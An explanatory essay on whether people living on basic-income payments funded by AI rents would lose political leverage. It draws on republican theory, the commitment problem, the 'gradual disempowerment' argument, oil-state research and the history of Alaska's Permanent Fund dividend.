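# Political dependence of citizens whose income comes from AI rents

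## How living on AI income could cost citizens political power

If AI systems come to do most paid work, many people may live on payments funded by AI profits. The money could come from AI firms or from a state that taxes or owns them. The best-known proposal is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone regardless of work or wealth. Such a payment could keep people out of poverty and still leave them politically weak. Workers have usually had some leverage because employers and governments needed them. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much of citizens' political power depends on being needed, and about whether elections and law could sustain that power without it.

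A bookkeeper who lost her job to software might live entirely on $2,000 a month from a public fund, which the government fills by taxing AI companies. Legislators could vote to reduce the payment, or an official could decide that she no longer qualifies. The companies could book their profits in another country, leaving less to tax. Whoever runs the payment system could block her account. She would have fewer ways to respond than she had as an employee. She could not strike, because nobody would depend on her work, and a threat to emigrate would not worry the government, because she would pay little tax. She could still vote, sue, protest or ask her relatives for help.

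### Rents, dependence and domination

In economics, a rent is the income an owner earns by controlling something scarce, beyond what is needed to keep the asset in use. AI rents go to those who control leading AI systems, the chips and data centers they run on, or access to them. These rents are smaller than AI revenue. For example, a company that leases out servers earns no rent if its price only covers power, new chips and an ordinary return on investment.

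*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) treats AI rent as the markup that a model's owner charges over the competitive cost of computing and labor. For illustration, it sets the rent at 25% of value added in cognitive work, based on evidence that American firms in general charged about 21% more than marginal cost in 1980 and about 61% more in 2016. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) suggests taxing profits or markups above a benchmark from before a firm adopted AI, or above-normal returns on AI-related capital. The choice of tax base matters to Dana because a fund financed only by rents would shrink if competition pushed AI prices down to cost, even while AI output grew.

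A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents, often paid by foreigners, and little from taxing its own people. The term is best known from work on oil exporters. The economist Hazem Beblawi, in *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987), added that only a few people in such a state generate the wealth, while the majority distribute or use it. He also thought the rent had to come from abroad, which Harvard's Belfer Center (2026) still lists among the conditions that define rents in the Middle East. Beblawi argued that a rent earned at home needs a productive domestic economy, and therefore a productive class alongside the rentiers. Automation puts that reasoning in doubt, since a country could have a productive AI sector with very few people working in it.

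Bargaining power is the ability to win concessions because the other side would lose something by refusing. Dependence means relying on a payment that one could not replace. Discretion is the freedom of an official, legislature or firm to change, withhold or redirect a payment without breaking a rule. Dana is plainly dependent, but that does not settle whether she is unfree. The philosopher Philip Pettit has given the most influential account of the difference between dependence and unfreedom.

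Pettit, who belongs to the republican tradition in political thought, asks readers of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) to think how it feels when their welfare depends on other people's decisions and they have no recourse. He calls this domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not anyone uses that power. In his view, people under a kindly master are still dominated, and they will tend to watch the master's moods and try to stay in his favor. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), Pettit again defines freedom as not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other."

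So Dana could depend on her payment without being dominated, as long as nobody could cut it at will. The later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* says domination can be remedied by either curbing the master's arbitrary power or reducing the subjects' dependency. Savings or a second source of income would make Dana less dependent. If the payment is all she has, her freedom depends on the rules that bind the payer. Those rules can leave the payer some discretion. Central bankers have plenty of it, and republicans accept this as long as the bankers answer for how they pursue publicly known goals. Theorists disagree about what makes power sufficiently controlled. Some think effective and publicly known rules are enough, while others require that the people affected share in the control. Under the second view, a well-run fund would still dominate recipients who had no say in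 it.

### Why governments and firms make concessions

Two works from 2025 give the fullest argument that people in Dana's position would lose their bargaining power. One is a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, *The Intelligence Curse*. The other is a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), *Gradual Disempowerment*, which covers culture and the wider economy as well as the state. On the state and its citizens they share an argument that runs roughly as follows:

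1. Governments and firms make concessions to ordinary people largely because they need those people's work, taxes and military service.
2. AI can provide the work, the revenue and the armed force instead.
3. Refusing people's demands will then cost governments and firms little.
4. Any payment that people still receive will therefore rest on the payer's goodwill.

The evidence for the first premise is mostly historical. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced responsive state institutions to rulers' reliance on their subjects. A government that needs skilled workers builds schools, and one that needs a motivated army drawn from the whole population has a reason to extend political rights. Drago and Laine make the same point about companies. Technology firms gave programmers stock options, free meals and laundry service because competitors would otherwise have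 hired them.

The second premise depends on what would replace each contribution. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. Drago and Laine propose tracking the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes, which averaged 11.5% in 2022 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. A much larger share would be a warning sign. Replacing police officers and soldiers is more alarming, because they can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats the population they come from risks losing their loyalty. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated weapons and surveillance to weaken both restraints. Replacing people fully would take robots as well as software, so the premise could hold for office work and tax revenue well before it holds for armies.

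It is less certain that citizens would then depend on goodwill. Drago and Laine give two reasons why the powerful care about ordinary people: they produce returns as workers and taxpayers, and they affect who stays in power, through votes or credible threats to the regime. Automation removes the first reason but does not by itself take away anyone's vote. Drago and Laine's conclusion therefore also requires that elections lose their force once governments no longer need the electorate for anything else. Kulveit and colleagues make this claim. They expect voting to continue while officials lean on AI advice that citizens cannot follow, and they expect governments to face weaker consequences for rolling back civil liberties. This forecast is plausible but so far untested in any country.

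In the essay on the social contract, Drago and Laine concede that cultures and institutions are slow to change and that incentives alone do not determine what a society will do. They reply that material incentives prevail in the long run, as when farming societies almost everywhere became hierarchical. That change took centuries, so it is weak evidence about whether Dana's payment would survive the next thirty years. They also accept that Norway escaped the usual fate of oil states, which they credit to the strong democracy and capable civil service it had before it found oil.

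A basic income can worsen citizens' loss of political power even as it solves the economic problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if a government distributes most of the AI wealth, citizens lose economic influence over the state and the state gains economic leverage over them. The government would depend less on their taxes, and they would have reason to fear losing its payments.

### The trouble with promises

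The people who control AI might sincerely promise, during the transition, to pay everyone a decent income for life. In their work on why nineteenth-century elites gave poorer men the vote, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explained why such promises are hard to believe. This "commitment problem" is central to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' (2024) account of their Nobel-winning research.

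In Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can only sometimes mount a revolution. The elite will pay to avert a revolution when one is possible, but it has no reason to keep paying once the threat passes, and everyone knows this in advance. Let *q* be the chance that a revolution is possible in any given period, *N* the largest net transfer that a poor person can get per period, and *β* the weight that people put on the next period relative to the present. The elite's best promise is then worth *β*(1 − *q*)*N*/(1 − *β*) less to a poor person than the transfers in every period that a democracy would deliver.

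For example, with *β* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.1, the democratic guarantee is worth 10*N* and the elite's promise only 1.9*N*. If the threat will never return, the promise is worth *N*, a single payment. In the model, elites who face a rare but serious threat therefore extend the vote instead of offering more money, because the vote gives the decision about future transfers to people who want them. When the threat is frequent, citizens can believe the elite's promises without any change in who governs. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party of the period, responded with a welfare state.

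Dana already has the vote, though, and the 2000 model assumes that nobody can take it back. *Our Argument*, a chapter of Acemoglu and Robinson's later book on democracy and dictatorship (2006), gives reasons why democracies tend to last. Overthrowing a democracy is costly. Parties and trade unions develop under it and fight to keep it, and the majority may gain more control over the army. Automation would weaken some of these supports, since unions shrink along with employment and an automated army needs few recruits.

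In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) argues that European elites shared wealth and power partly because unrest threatened their safety and stopped their factories. If AI makes strikes harmless and protest easy to suppress, he writes, elites will have no incentive to support a basic income. He presents this as a tail risk rather than a forecast.

### An illustration with numbers

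Automation weakens the leverage citizens get from threatening to strike, as an invented example shows. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, and workers threaten a strike that has a 50% chance of succeeding and would destroy 60 units if it did. Refusing their demands would lose the rulers 30 units on average (0.5 × 60), so they will concede up to 30. If AI does nearly all the work and human labor accounts for only 5 units, the same strike threatens an average loss of 2.5 units (0.5 × 5), and the rulers will concede no more than that.

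Elections give citizens a second source of leverage. If holding office is worth 50 units to the rulers, and cutting payments would lower their chance of re-election by 40 percentage points, a cut lowers their expected payoff by another 20 units (0.4 × 50).

| Situation | Leverage from strikes | Leverage from votes | Most that rulers would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do most work, elections bind | 30 | 20 | 50 |
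| AI does most work, elections bind | 2.5 | 20 | 22.5 |
| AI does most work, elections do not bind | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Automation alone cuts citizens' total power by more than half, and votes supply almost nine tenths of what remains. Citizens would still have considerable power, but nearly all of it would depend on an honest vote count, an opposition that can campaign, losers who leave office, and an elected government that actually controls the payment.

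The table treats the two kinds of leverage as independent, which overstates how much power citizens would keep. Workers who can stop production can also punish a government that cancels an election. With only 2.5 units of strike leverage, voters would be much less able to defend elections. Office could also become more valuable if whoever governs controls the AI revenue. Rulers would then do more to please voters, but would also gain more from no longer having to answer to them.

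### Pensioners and others who already live on transfers

In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Phil Trammell and Anson Ho (2026) of the research institute Epoch AI say it may be too fatalistic to think that living on AI income would cost citizens political power. They observe that practically every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labor it does not value highly, among them the destitute, the disabled and above all the elderly. Nothing rules out a society that keeps doing this indefinitely. They compare it to tax enforcement. A rich person who cheats on taxes faces a legal system funded by other rich people, who keep paying because they would face the same treatment if they stopped.

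This is a serious problem for any version of the argument in which people get only what they can extract through their labor. Retired teachers cannot strike either, yet they still receive their pensions. In the illustration, pensioners have almost no strike leverage and depend on the other column, and they are known for defending their benefits by voting.

But pensioners are a minority in an economy sustained by other people's work. Most workers have parents and expect to grow old, so they have their own reasons to protect pensions, and a government that angered them would risk strikes and lost tax revenue. A retired teacher can also point to decades of contributions. If nearly everyone lived on transfers, there would be no large group of workers to defend the recipients, and young people who had never held a job could not claim to have paid in. The pensioner example shows that payments can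 continue after the recipient is no longer useful as a worker, but not whether they would continue if the government needed hardly any workers.

Trammell and Ho grant that such transfers would depend on wealthy people continuing to hold one another to the rules, and that one might understandably hope for something more secure. By the same logic, they write, robot owners could support everyone else without any public policy if each owner cooperated only with owners who made an annual gift. A shock or a renegotiation among the owners could disrupt that arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. They are interested in how much control over capital, beyond the income from it, different schemes would give citizens.

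### Four powers over a payment

Whether Dana has something firmer depends on details that the general argument passes over. "The payer" is rarely one person or office. Control over a payment consists of four powers, which different people may hold:

- **The power to fund it.** Legislators can raise or repeal the tax behind Dana's payment, and AI companies can shift profits out of its reach. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the rent on AI intellectual property stays mobile wherever the servers are. Carvalho expects that governments short of income tax would have to strike a deal with the AI sector, which would gain a say in what they finance.
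- **The power to set its size.** A legislature may fix the amount each year, or a formula may do it. A payment can survive for decades and still lose most of its value because someone chose not to raise it with prices.
- **The power to decide who gets it and on what conditions.** Under most welfare programs, officials judge whether an applicant is really looking for work or really lost a job through no fault of their own. *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?* (2025) explains that some republican philosophers favor a UBI because it removes most of these judgments. Some would also write it into the constitution, to protect it from shifting majorities.
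- **The power to move or stop the money.** Banks, payment companies and agencies can delay or block a transfer to someone whose right to it nobody disputes.

A rule that restrains one of these powers may leave the others unrestrained. If Dana's payment is an entitlement, the law requires the state to pay everyone who meets stated criteria, so an official can't stop her payments just because he dislikes her. But legislators can still change the law, and if her bank account were frozen, she couldn't use the money to buy groceries even though she was still entitled to it.

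Power over eligibility also separates programmatic politics from clientelism. A programmatic transfer follows published rules that ignore how recipients vote. Politicians may win gratitude for it, but Dana can campaign for the opposition and keep her income. Under clientelism, politicians give benefits in exchange for political support and have some way to check that people deliver it. A party may learn enough without seeing anyone's ballot, by tracking who registers, attends rallies or turns out on election day, and recipients who merely believe it is watching may comply. In the illustration, votes were worth 20 units because people could punish a government that cut their payments. Votes are worth less if each person expects to lose the payment for trying to do so.

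## What oil states show about rents and accountability

Many oil-exporting governments have relied mainly on rents for decades, so their history offers evidence on whether a government that does not need its citizens' taxes still has to listen to them. Since about 1980, dictatorships with more oil income have been less likely to become democracies. It is less clear that oil income causes existing democracies to fail, which is the greater worry for voters who might come to live on AI income.

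### How oil money can free a government from its citizens

Research on rentier states began with a 1970 essay on Iran by the economist Hossein Mahdavy, as Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. Oil rents interested him because oil production had little connection to the rest of the economy. Mahdavy wrote mostly about Iranian industry, but he ended by observing that a government with this kind of income could grow without taxing its people and could afford both to bribe pressure groups and to coerce dissidents.

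Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, who edited a volume on the subject in 1987, helped turn this remark into a theory. They and others described "allocation states", which mainly hand out money rather than collect it. The theory reversed the old slogan "no taxation without representation", holding that there would be no representation without taxation. It describes three ways oil income can weaken accountability.

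The idea behind the tax channel is that people who pay taxes want to know where the money goes, and can evade or refuse payment until they get a say. A government with oil revenue can keep taxes low and avoid that pressure. Suppose two governments each spend $10 billion a year. One raises $9 billion of it from taxes, while the other raises $1 billion from taxes and the rest from oil. If people withheld half their taxes, the first government would lose $4.5 billion and the second $500 million.

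Through the spending channel, the government gives public jobs, subsidies or free services to people who might otherwise join the opposition. These people then have more to lose if the regime falls, so the opposition finds fewer recruits.

Oil money can also pay for repression. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) describes governments that spend heavily to secure the loyalty of their armed forces, which then suppress civic groups and silence dissent. An oil-rich government can often pay for a larger army without cutting the schools or clinics that a poorer one might have to give up.

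Early case studies illustrated these channels but did not test them. They covered Middle Eastern states with long histories of autocracy and did not compare them with countries that lacked oil. Iran's 1979 revolution showed that oil income does not guarantee a ruler's survival. The sociologist Theda Skocpol traced the Shah's weakness partly to his reliance on oil, which had let him govern without allying with any independent social class.

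### The dispute over the statistics

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross tested whether the theory held outside the Middle East, using yearly data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries whose fuel exports were larger relative to their economies scored lower on Polity, a standard index that runs from full autocracy to full democracy.

The result had two weaknesses. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and Ross's statistical controls could not capture all of them. His measure of oil wealth was also partly a measure of poverty. Poor countries export more of their oil because their own people cannot afford to use it, as Ross (2015) himself later explained in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*

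Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with itself over time, using data on 163 countries going back to 1800. They used country fixed effects, which remove the influence of anything permanent about a country, such as its geography or colonial past. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on resources, and many versions of the analysis pointed to a resource blessing. When they plotted the histories of 53 resource-reliant countries, only eight showed the pattern that the resource curse predicts. Nineteen showed the opposite, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

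Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and argued that data from most of those two centuries could not test the theory, which is about what governments do with rents. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person until 1918, and in 1949 only four did. For decades after that, a handful of Western companies kept most of the rent from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s governments across the developing world nationalized their oil industries or forced the companies to accept new contracts. According to one estimate they cite, expropriation raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

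They also objected to studying oil states in isolation. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but the rest of the world changed much more. From 1940 to 1980, countries with at least $100 of oil income per person became democratic at almost the same rate as countries with less. After 1980, countries below that threshold became democratic more than twice as often as those above it. With the threshold at $500, they did so five times as often.

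Andersen and Ross then allowed the effect of oil to differ before and after 1980, and found that it turned negative after 1980, even with country fixed effects. In one version, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person (one standard deviation) lowered a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. When they moved the break to 1984, the drop was 4.7 points. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. They think both figures are too low, because the model averages the effect across dictatorships and democracies.

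They also could not prove that nationalization caused the change, because they lacked reliable data on when each government took control. Oil prices also rose sharply in 1973–74 and 1978–79, so governments gained a larger share of the rents just as the rents grew. Whether the harm came from the larger share or the larger rents would matter a great deal to a country deciding who should own its AI industry.

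Missing data explain some of the disagreement. Dictatorships publish fewer statistics than democracies, so researchers who discard incomplete records tend to discard dictatorships. Lall's *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* found that Haber and Menaldo had lost two thirds of their eligible records this way. The missing records included those of 33 oil-producing autocracies, among them every major producer that had never democratized. Ross's 2001 study had the opposite problem, since it left out many autocracies with little or no oil.

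Lall replaced each missing value with several plausible values estimated from the rest of the data. Ross's original effect shrank by about three quarters and was no longer statistically significant once Lall controlled for region. The apparent resource blessing in Haber and Menaldo's results also disappeared. The negative effect after 1980 remained and grew by more than a third. About 40% of the records in the post-1980 test contain at least one filled-in value, so that result depends on how accurately the method estimates what governments did not report.

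Another possibility is that autocracy leads to oil production rather than the reverse. Ross answers that companies avoid exploring in badly governed countries. Rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometer as developing or formerly Soviet countries. If oil had no political effect, he argues, the worst-governed countries should therefore appear to have less oil than others.

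In *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, Ahmadov (2013) pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy. The association was too large to dismiss, but it varied considerably between regions and between countries with different institutions. However, Lall notes that 27 of the 29 studies had discarded incomplete records, a flaw that pooling cannot remove.

### A general law or a regional history

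Smith and Waldner accept that most published research supports a political resource curse. They argue that the curse is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula and that researchers have wrongly generalized from that region to the world. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic while Middle Eastern ones have stayed autocratic. Some Southeast Asian producers became democratic and others stayed autocratic, while most African ones made some progress toward democracy before stalling. Smith and Waldner attribute these differences to each regime's institutions and the groups that support it.

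Smith and Waldner also suspect survivorship bias, because the data include only states that lasted. If oil helped tiny Gulf monarchies remain independent while larger neighbors absorbed similar monarchies without oil, the data would contain the survivors but no comparable states without oil. After correcting for this bias, they found no evidence of a curse. They also found signs that oil had helped some new democracies last in recent decades.

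The Gulf monarchies do not account for the whole pattern. According to Ross, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became democratic between 1960 and 2008. Most of the oil-rich countries that did not democratize were in the Middle East and North Africa, but the group also included Russia, Angola, Gabon, Brunei and Malaysia. These cases are too few and too different from one another to establish a general rule.

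### Dictatorships that last and democracies that fail

Oil could be negatively linked to democracy because it helps dictators survive, or because it helps elected leaders dismantle democracy. If only the first is true, the evidence from oil states is mainly about people who never had a meaningful vote, and is much less useful for predicting what would happen in an established democracy that starts to live on rents.

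In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Ross tested the two possibilities separately with data on 174 countries. Lall reproduced the estimates, and filling in the missing data hardly changed them. The table uses Ross's coefficients to show roughly how a country's yearly odds of switching regime change when its oil income per person is ten times higher.

| Period | Odds that a dictatorship becomes democratic | Odds that a democracy becomes authoritarian |
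|---|---|---|
| 1960–1979 | 16% lower (could be chance) | 24% higher (could be chance) |
| 1980–2006 | 26% lower | 75% higher |

Democracies rarely fail, so their yearly risk stays low even after this increase. If a democracy had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, 75% higher odds would raise that to about 1.7%. Ross attributes the increase to oil strengthening whoever is in office. An elected leader can use the money to cut taxes and raise spending, and voters who like the results may tolerate the removal of checks on the leader's power.

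Ross expected poor democracies to be more vulnerable because their institutions tend to be weaker and their voters easier to win over with money. The estimate was marginally significant for democracies with average incomes below $5,000 and not significant for richer ones. But the two estimates were almost the same size, and the one for richer democracies was much less precise, so its lack of significance gives them little reassurance.

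Other studies disagree about whether oil harms democracies, though the evidence on dictatorships is much more consistent. Andersen and Ross cite research finding that oil keeps autocracies in place but has no average effect on democracies. Some researchers have found that oil stabilizes democracies, and Terry Lynn Karl argued that it had helped create and sustain Venezuela's democracy before the country's decline. But Nathan Jensen and Leonard Wantchekon found that African countries that relied heavily on natural resources were more likely to slide back toward autocracy between 1994 and 1998. Many of those countries had only just begun holding competitive elections.

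Established democracies may have some protection. In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) studied 12 developing countries where oil discoveries had peaked and new finds were becoming less frequent. They compared each country with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of countries that had not gone through such a peak and that together resembled the country before its peak. They reasoned that rulers who expect less new oil will try harder to keep rivals away from what remains.

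On average, democracy scores ended up 8% below those of the synthetic controls. Cameroon, for example, scored −4 on a scale from −10 to 10, while its synthetic control scored 6. India and Colombia were the only countries with high democracy scores before the peak, and neither showed an effect clearly distinguishable from chance.

Two countries are weak evidence for a general rule, and the comparisons are strained. The synthetic India is 52% Japan and 43% Costa Rica, and more than five times as rich per person as the real one. The synthetic Colombia is 88% Spain. The sample also leaves out rich democracies with oil, such as Norway, which might have provided better evidence. Something other than elections may have protected India and Colombia. Ahmadov found that the effect of oil depended less on a country's previous regime than on a broader set of economic and political institutions.

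Guyana is a new test of whether oil rents weaken accountability. ExxonMobil found vast oil deposits off its coast in 2015, and by 2025 oil supplied more than 37% of government revenue. The government that took office in 2015 lost a confidence vote in 2018, delayed the election that the constitution required, and then refused for five months to accept defeat. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) blames winner-take-all politics in an ethnically divided country rather than oil, and points to a long record of similar conduct. In 2014, before the discovery, a president from the rival party had suspended parliament to avoid a confidence vote.

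That record shows that Guyana's politicians did not need oil to break democratic rules. It does not rule out oil's influence, because the leaders who clung to office in 2020 knew how much money the next government would control. They eventually left under domestic and foreign pressure. Guyana has had large oil revenues for only a few years, too short a time to see whether they entrench whoever governs.

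### What happens when oil revenue falls

If oil income weakens accountability, losing that income should help restore accountability. Andersen and colleagues followed 36 countries whose oil production per person peaked between 1960 and 2019 and then declined for at least a decade. Before the peak, their democracy scores moved in line with the average for the group. Fifteen years after the peak, they had risen about nine points relative to that average, on a 100-point scale. Countries that peaked after 1980 gained about 13 points, while the gain for earlier peaks was smaller and could have been due to chance. This difference fits the idea that oil mattered politically only once governments collected the rents.

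The timing also offers some evidence of how oil rents weaken accountability. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak, and ten years later it was lower by about 10% of GDP. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. Killings and torture by government agents did not increase during the first several years and later declined sharply. These changes would be expected if governments could no longer afford to buy off or suppress their opponents, although another event around the time of the peak could have produced the same sequence. Even after these gains, the countries remained much less democratic than those without oil.

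These national figures cannot isolate the effect of taxes, because a government that loses oil revenue may raise taxes, cut benefits and pay its soldiers less at the same time. Evidence from American states, where private companies own the oil and coal, isolates it a little better. Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe studied state politics back to the late 1920s and, according to Smith and Waldner's summary, found that states with more oil and coal rents had lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor. Part of the pattern can therefore appear in a rich democracy, but its cause is uncertain. Voters who pay little tax may watch the governor less closely, or they may simply be pleased with the low taxes.

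Experiments can separate these explanations. Researchers can tell some randomly chosen people that a public budget comes from their taxes, tell others that it comes from oil or foreign aid, and compare how closely each group monitors the spending. Paler has tested this in Indonesia, and de la Cuesta, Martin, Milner and Nielson in Ghana and Uganda. Lall counts such field experiments among the more innovative attempts to rule out reverse causation. Even a large difference between the groups would show only how people respond to learning where money comes from. It would not show how people in rentier states behave after a lifetime of paying almost no tax, or whether closer monitoring would change what a dictator does.

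### Why Oman built schools and Equatorial Guinea did not

The spending channel depends on rulers sharing the money, and many do not. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which were both desperately poor in the 1970s and have had autocratic rule ever since. Between 1995 and 2014, each received slightly more than $8,000 a year in resource rents per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept the oil wealth for itself, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, down from 263 in 1971.

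Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers pay for broad welfare when an organized mass movement threatens to overthrow them. Oman's history supports this, because generous welfare began several years after oil revenue arrived. Sultan Said refused to share the new wealth and thought education would make his subjects rebellious. His 1968 budget gave 75% of spending to defense, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. By then a leftist rebellion in the south aimed to take over the whole country, and in 1970 a second group began attacks closer to the capital.

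That July, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing. The new sultan and his British advisers believed development was needed to prevent a revolution. Total spending more than doubled by 1971. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. British diplomats reported that the new services were drawing rebels back to the government's side. It is hard to say how much the schools helped, because Qaboos also expanded the army. In 1975 he still spent 45% of a much larger budget on defense and security, and by 1976 his forces had defeated the rebels.

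To see whether Oman was typical, Eibl and Hertog used synthetic controls to estimate how countries that faced serious movements against the regime would have developed without them. Where oil-rich governments faced a movement that wanted to take over the central state, secondary school enrollment was about 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than it would otherwise have been. Access to health care and education also became more equal. Similar movements in countries without much oil had no consistent benefit, presumably because governments there could not afford to respond. Separatist movements in oil states did not reliably lead to more welfare, which makes sense if national schools and clinics do little to satisfy people who want to leave the country.

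The enrollment result rests on only nine oil-rich countries, and the overall pattern holds for leftist movements but not for religious or fascist ones. Still, it suggests that people in oil states received more when they could endanger their rulers, even though the rulers did not need their work or taxes. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account of nineteenth-century Europe, the threat of revolution won poorer men the vote, whereas Omanis got schools and clinics. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers prefer to offer welfare rather than the vote because they can afford it and keep control of policy. Qaboos was still ruling Oman as an autocrat 40 years after the coup.

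## Alaska's dividend and the politicians who set its size

Unlike Omanis, Alaskans can vote out the people who control their oil money. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which now holds about $92 billion. A formula determined the amount for more than three decades. Since 2016 politicians have set it each year, usually at half the formula amount or less, though the formula is still in state law.

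### What the constitution protects

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to create the fund. At least 25% of the state's mineral royalties, lease payments and similar revenue must go into it. The state may only invest this money, called the principal, and spending it would require another constitutional amendment. Justice Winfree wrote in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) that the rule was meant to save for the future and to keep politicians from wasting the oil money they expected.

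The fund's investment income has no such protection. Under the amendment it goes to the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law." Since 1982 the legislature has kept it in a separate earnings reserve, which legislators can spend through the ordinary budget. At the end of the last fiscal year, the principal was about $74 billion and the earnings reserve about $18 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2026), which manages the money.

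The dividend rests on ordinary statute. The legislature's first plan, passed in 1980, paid longtime residents more than newcomers, and the US Supreme Court struck it down for denying residents equal protection. In 1982 the state paid every eligible resident $1,000 instead. After that it used a formula with three steps:

1. Add up the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years and take 21% of the total, slightly more than one average year's income.
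2. Move half of that sum from the earnings reserve to a dividend account.
3. Adjust for administrative costs and a few other items, then divide by the number of eligible people.

*Brad Keithley's Chart of the Week* works through the formula for 2016. Keithley campaigns for larger dividends, but his method follows the statute. The fund had earned about $13.1 billion over five years. 21% of that is $2.758 billion, and half of this amount is $1.379 billion. Divided among the 638,178 people paid that year, it comes to $2,161 each, or roughly $2,050 after adjustments.

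The dividend still varied under the formula. It rose from $900 in 2013 to $1,884 in 2014, when losses from the financial crisis dropped out of the five-year total. Legislators approved the amount the formula produced, as they had in earlier years, rather than choosing one themselves.

### How politicians took control of the amount

In 1999 Alaska held an advisory vote on using some of the fund's earnings to help pay for government, and about 83% of voters said no. Opponents had warned both liberals and conservatives that legislators who could spend the earnings would feel less pressure to raise taxes or cut spending. Legislators kept funding the full dividend for another 16 years.

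Then oil prices collapsed and left the state with large deficits. In May 2016 the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. The legislature could have overridden him with a three-quarters vote but never held one, and Alaskans received $1,022 each. Walker told the Associated Press (2017) that the veto was by far his hardest decision as governor, and that it was necessary for there to be any future dividends.

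State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. Alaska's constitution forbids the legislature to dedicate revenue (reserve it in advance for a particular purpose) because the founders wanted legislators and the governor to reconsider all spending each year. Wielechowski argued that the 1976 amendment exempted the fund's income from this rule. He said the words "unless otherwise provided by law" let the legislature send money to dividends automatically, without a yearly appropriation that a governor could veto.

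The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in August 2017, mainly because of the wording of the ban, which exempts dedications "as provided in section 15", the section that created the fund. The court read "provided" as "supplied". Section 15 dedicates mineral revenue to the fund but does not dedicate the income the fund earns. The phrase Wielechowski relied on only lets the legislature deposit that income somewhere other than the general fund.

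The amendment's history partly supported Wielechowski. Two House committee chairs wrote in 1976 that the phrase would give future legislatures "the maximum flexibility", and mentioned dividends as a possible use. In 1980 the state's attorney general thought automatic dividends were probably legal. But the court found no sign that legislators or voters in 1976 had meant to exempt the income from the yearly budget, and it would have expected public debate over so large a change. Legislators had also appropriated the dividend money every year since 1982, apparently in case the courts required it.

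The court also upheld the veto. A governor may reduce an appropriation but may not add to it or redirect it, and an earlier ruling had let a governor veto bonuses for elderly residents even though a statute required them. Winfree concludes that without another constitutional amendment, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs." Alaskans therefore cannot force the state to transfer the formula amount, although the statute orders it to.

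### A limit on withdrawals without a rule for dividing them

In 2018 the legislature passed a law limiting how much the state takes from the fund each year. The limit is now 5% of the fund's average value over five years. The law sends the whole withdrawal to the general fund and leaves legislators to divide it between dividends and public services.

The 2026 budget shows how much discretion politicians have over the dividend. The draw was about $4.0 billion. Governor Mike Dunleavy asked for a full formula dividend, which would have cost $2.37 billion. The Legislative Finance Division's *The Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* estimated that this would leave the state about $1.54 billion short. According to the division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026), the House approved $992 million, enough for about $1,500 per recipient, but the Senate cut that to $674 million, or $1,000 per recipient, and its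 figure became law. Dunleavy could have vetoed some of this money but could not have added any.

| Year | Formula amount (estimated after 2015) | Amount paid | Dividend's share of the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | $2,072 | – |
| 2016 | $2,050 | $1,022 | – |
| 2017 | $2,350 | $1,100 | – |
| 2018 | $3,000 | $1,600 | 38% |
| 2019 | $2,900 | $1,606 | 37% |
| 2020 | $2,900 | $992 | 22% |
| 2021 | $3,500–3,900 | $1,114 | 24% |
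| 2022 | $3,000–4,250 | $3,284, including $662 energy relief | 50% |
| 2023 | $3,100–4,400 | $1,312 | 25% |
| 2024 | $3,650 | $1,702, including $298 energy relief | 25% |
| 2025 | $3,800 | $1,000 | 18% |
| 2026 | $3,800 | $1,200, including $200 energy relief | 17% |

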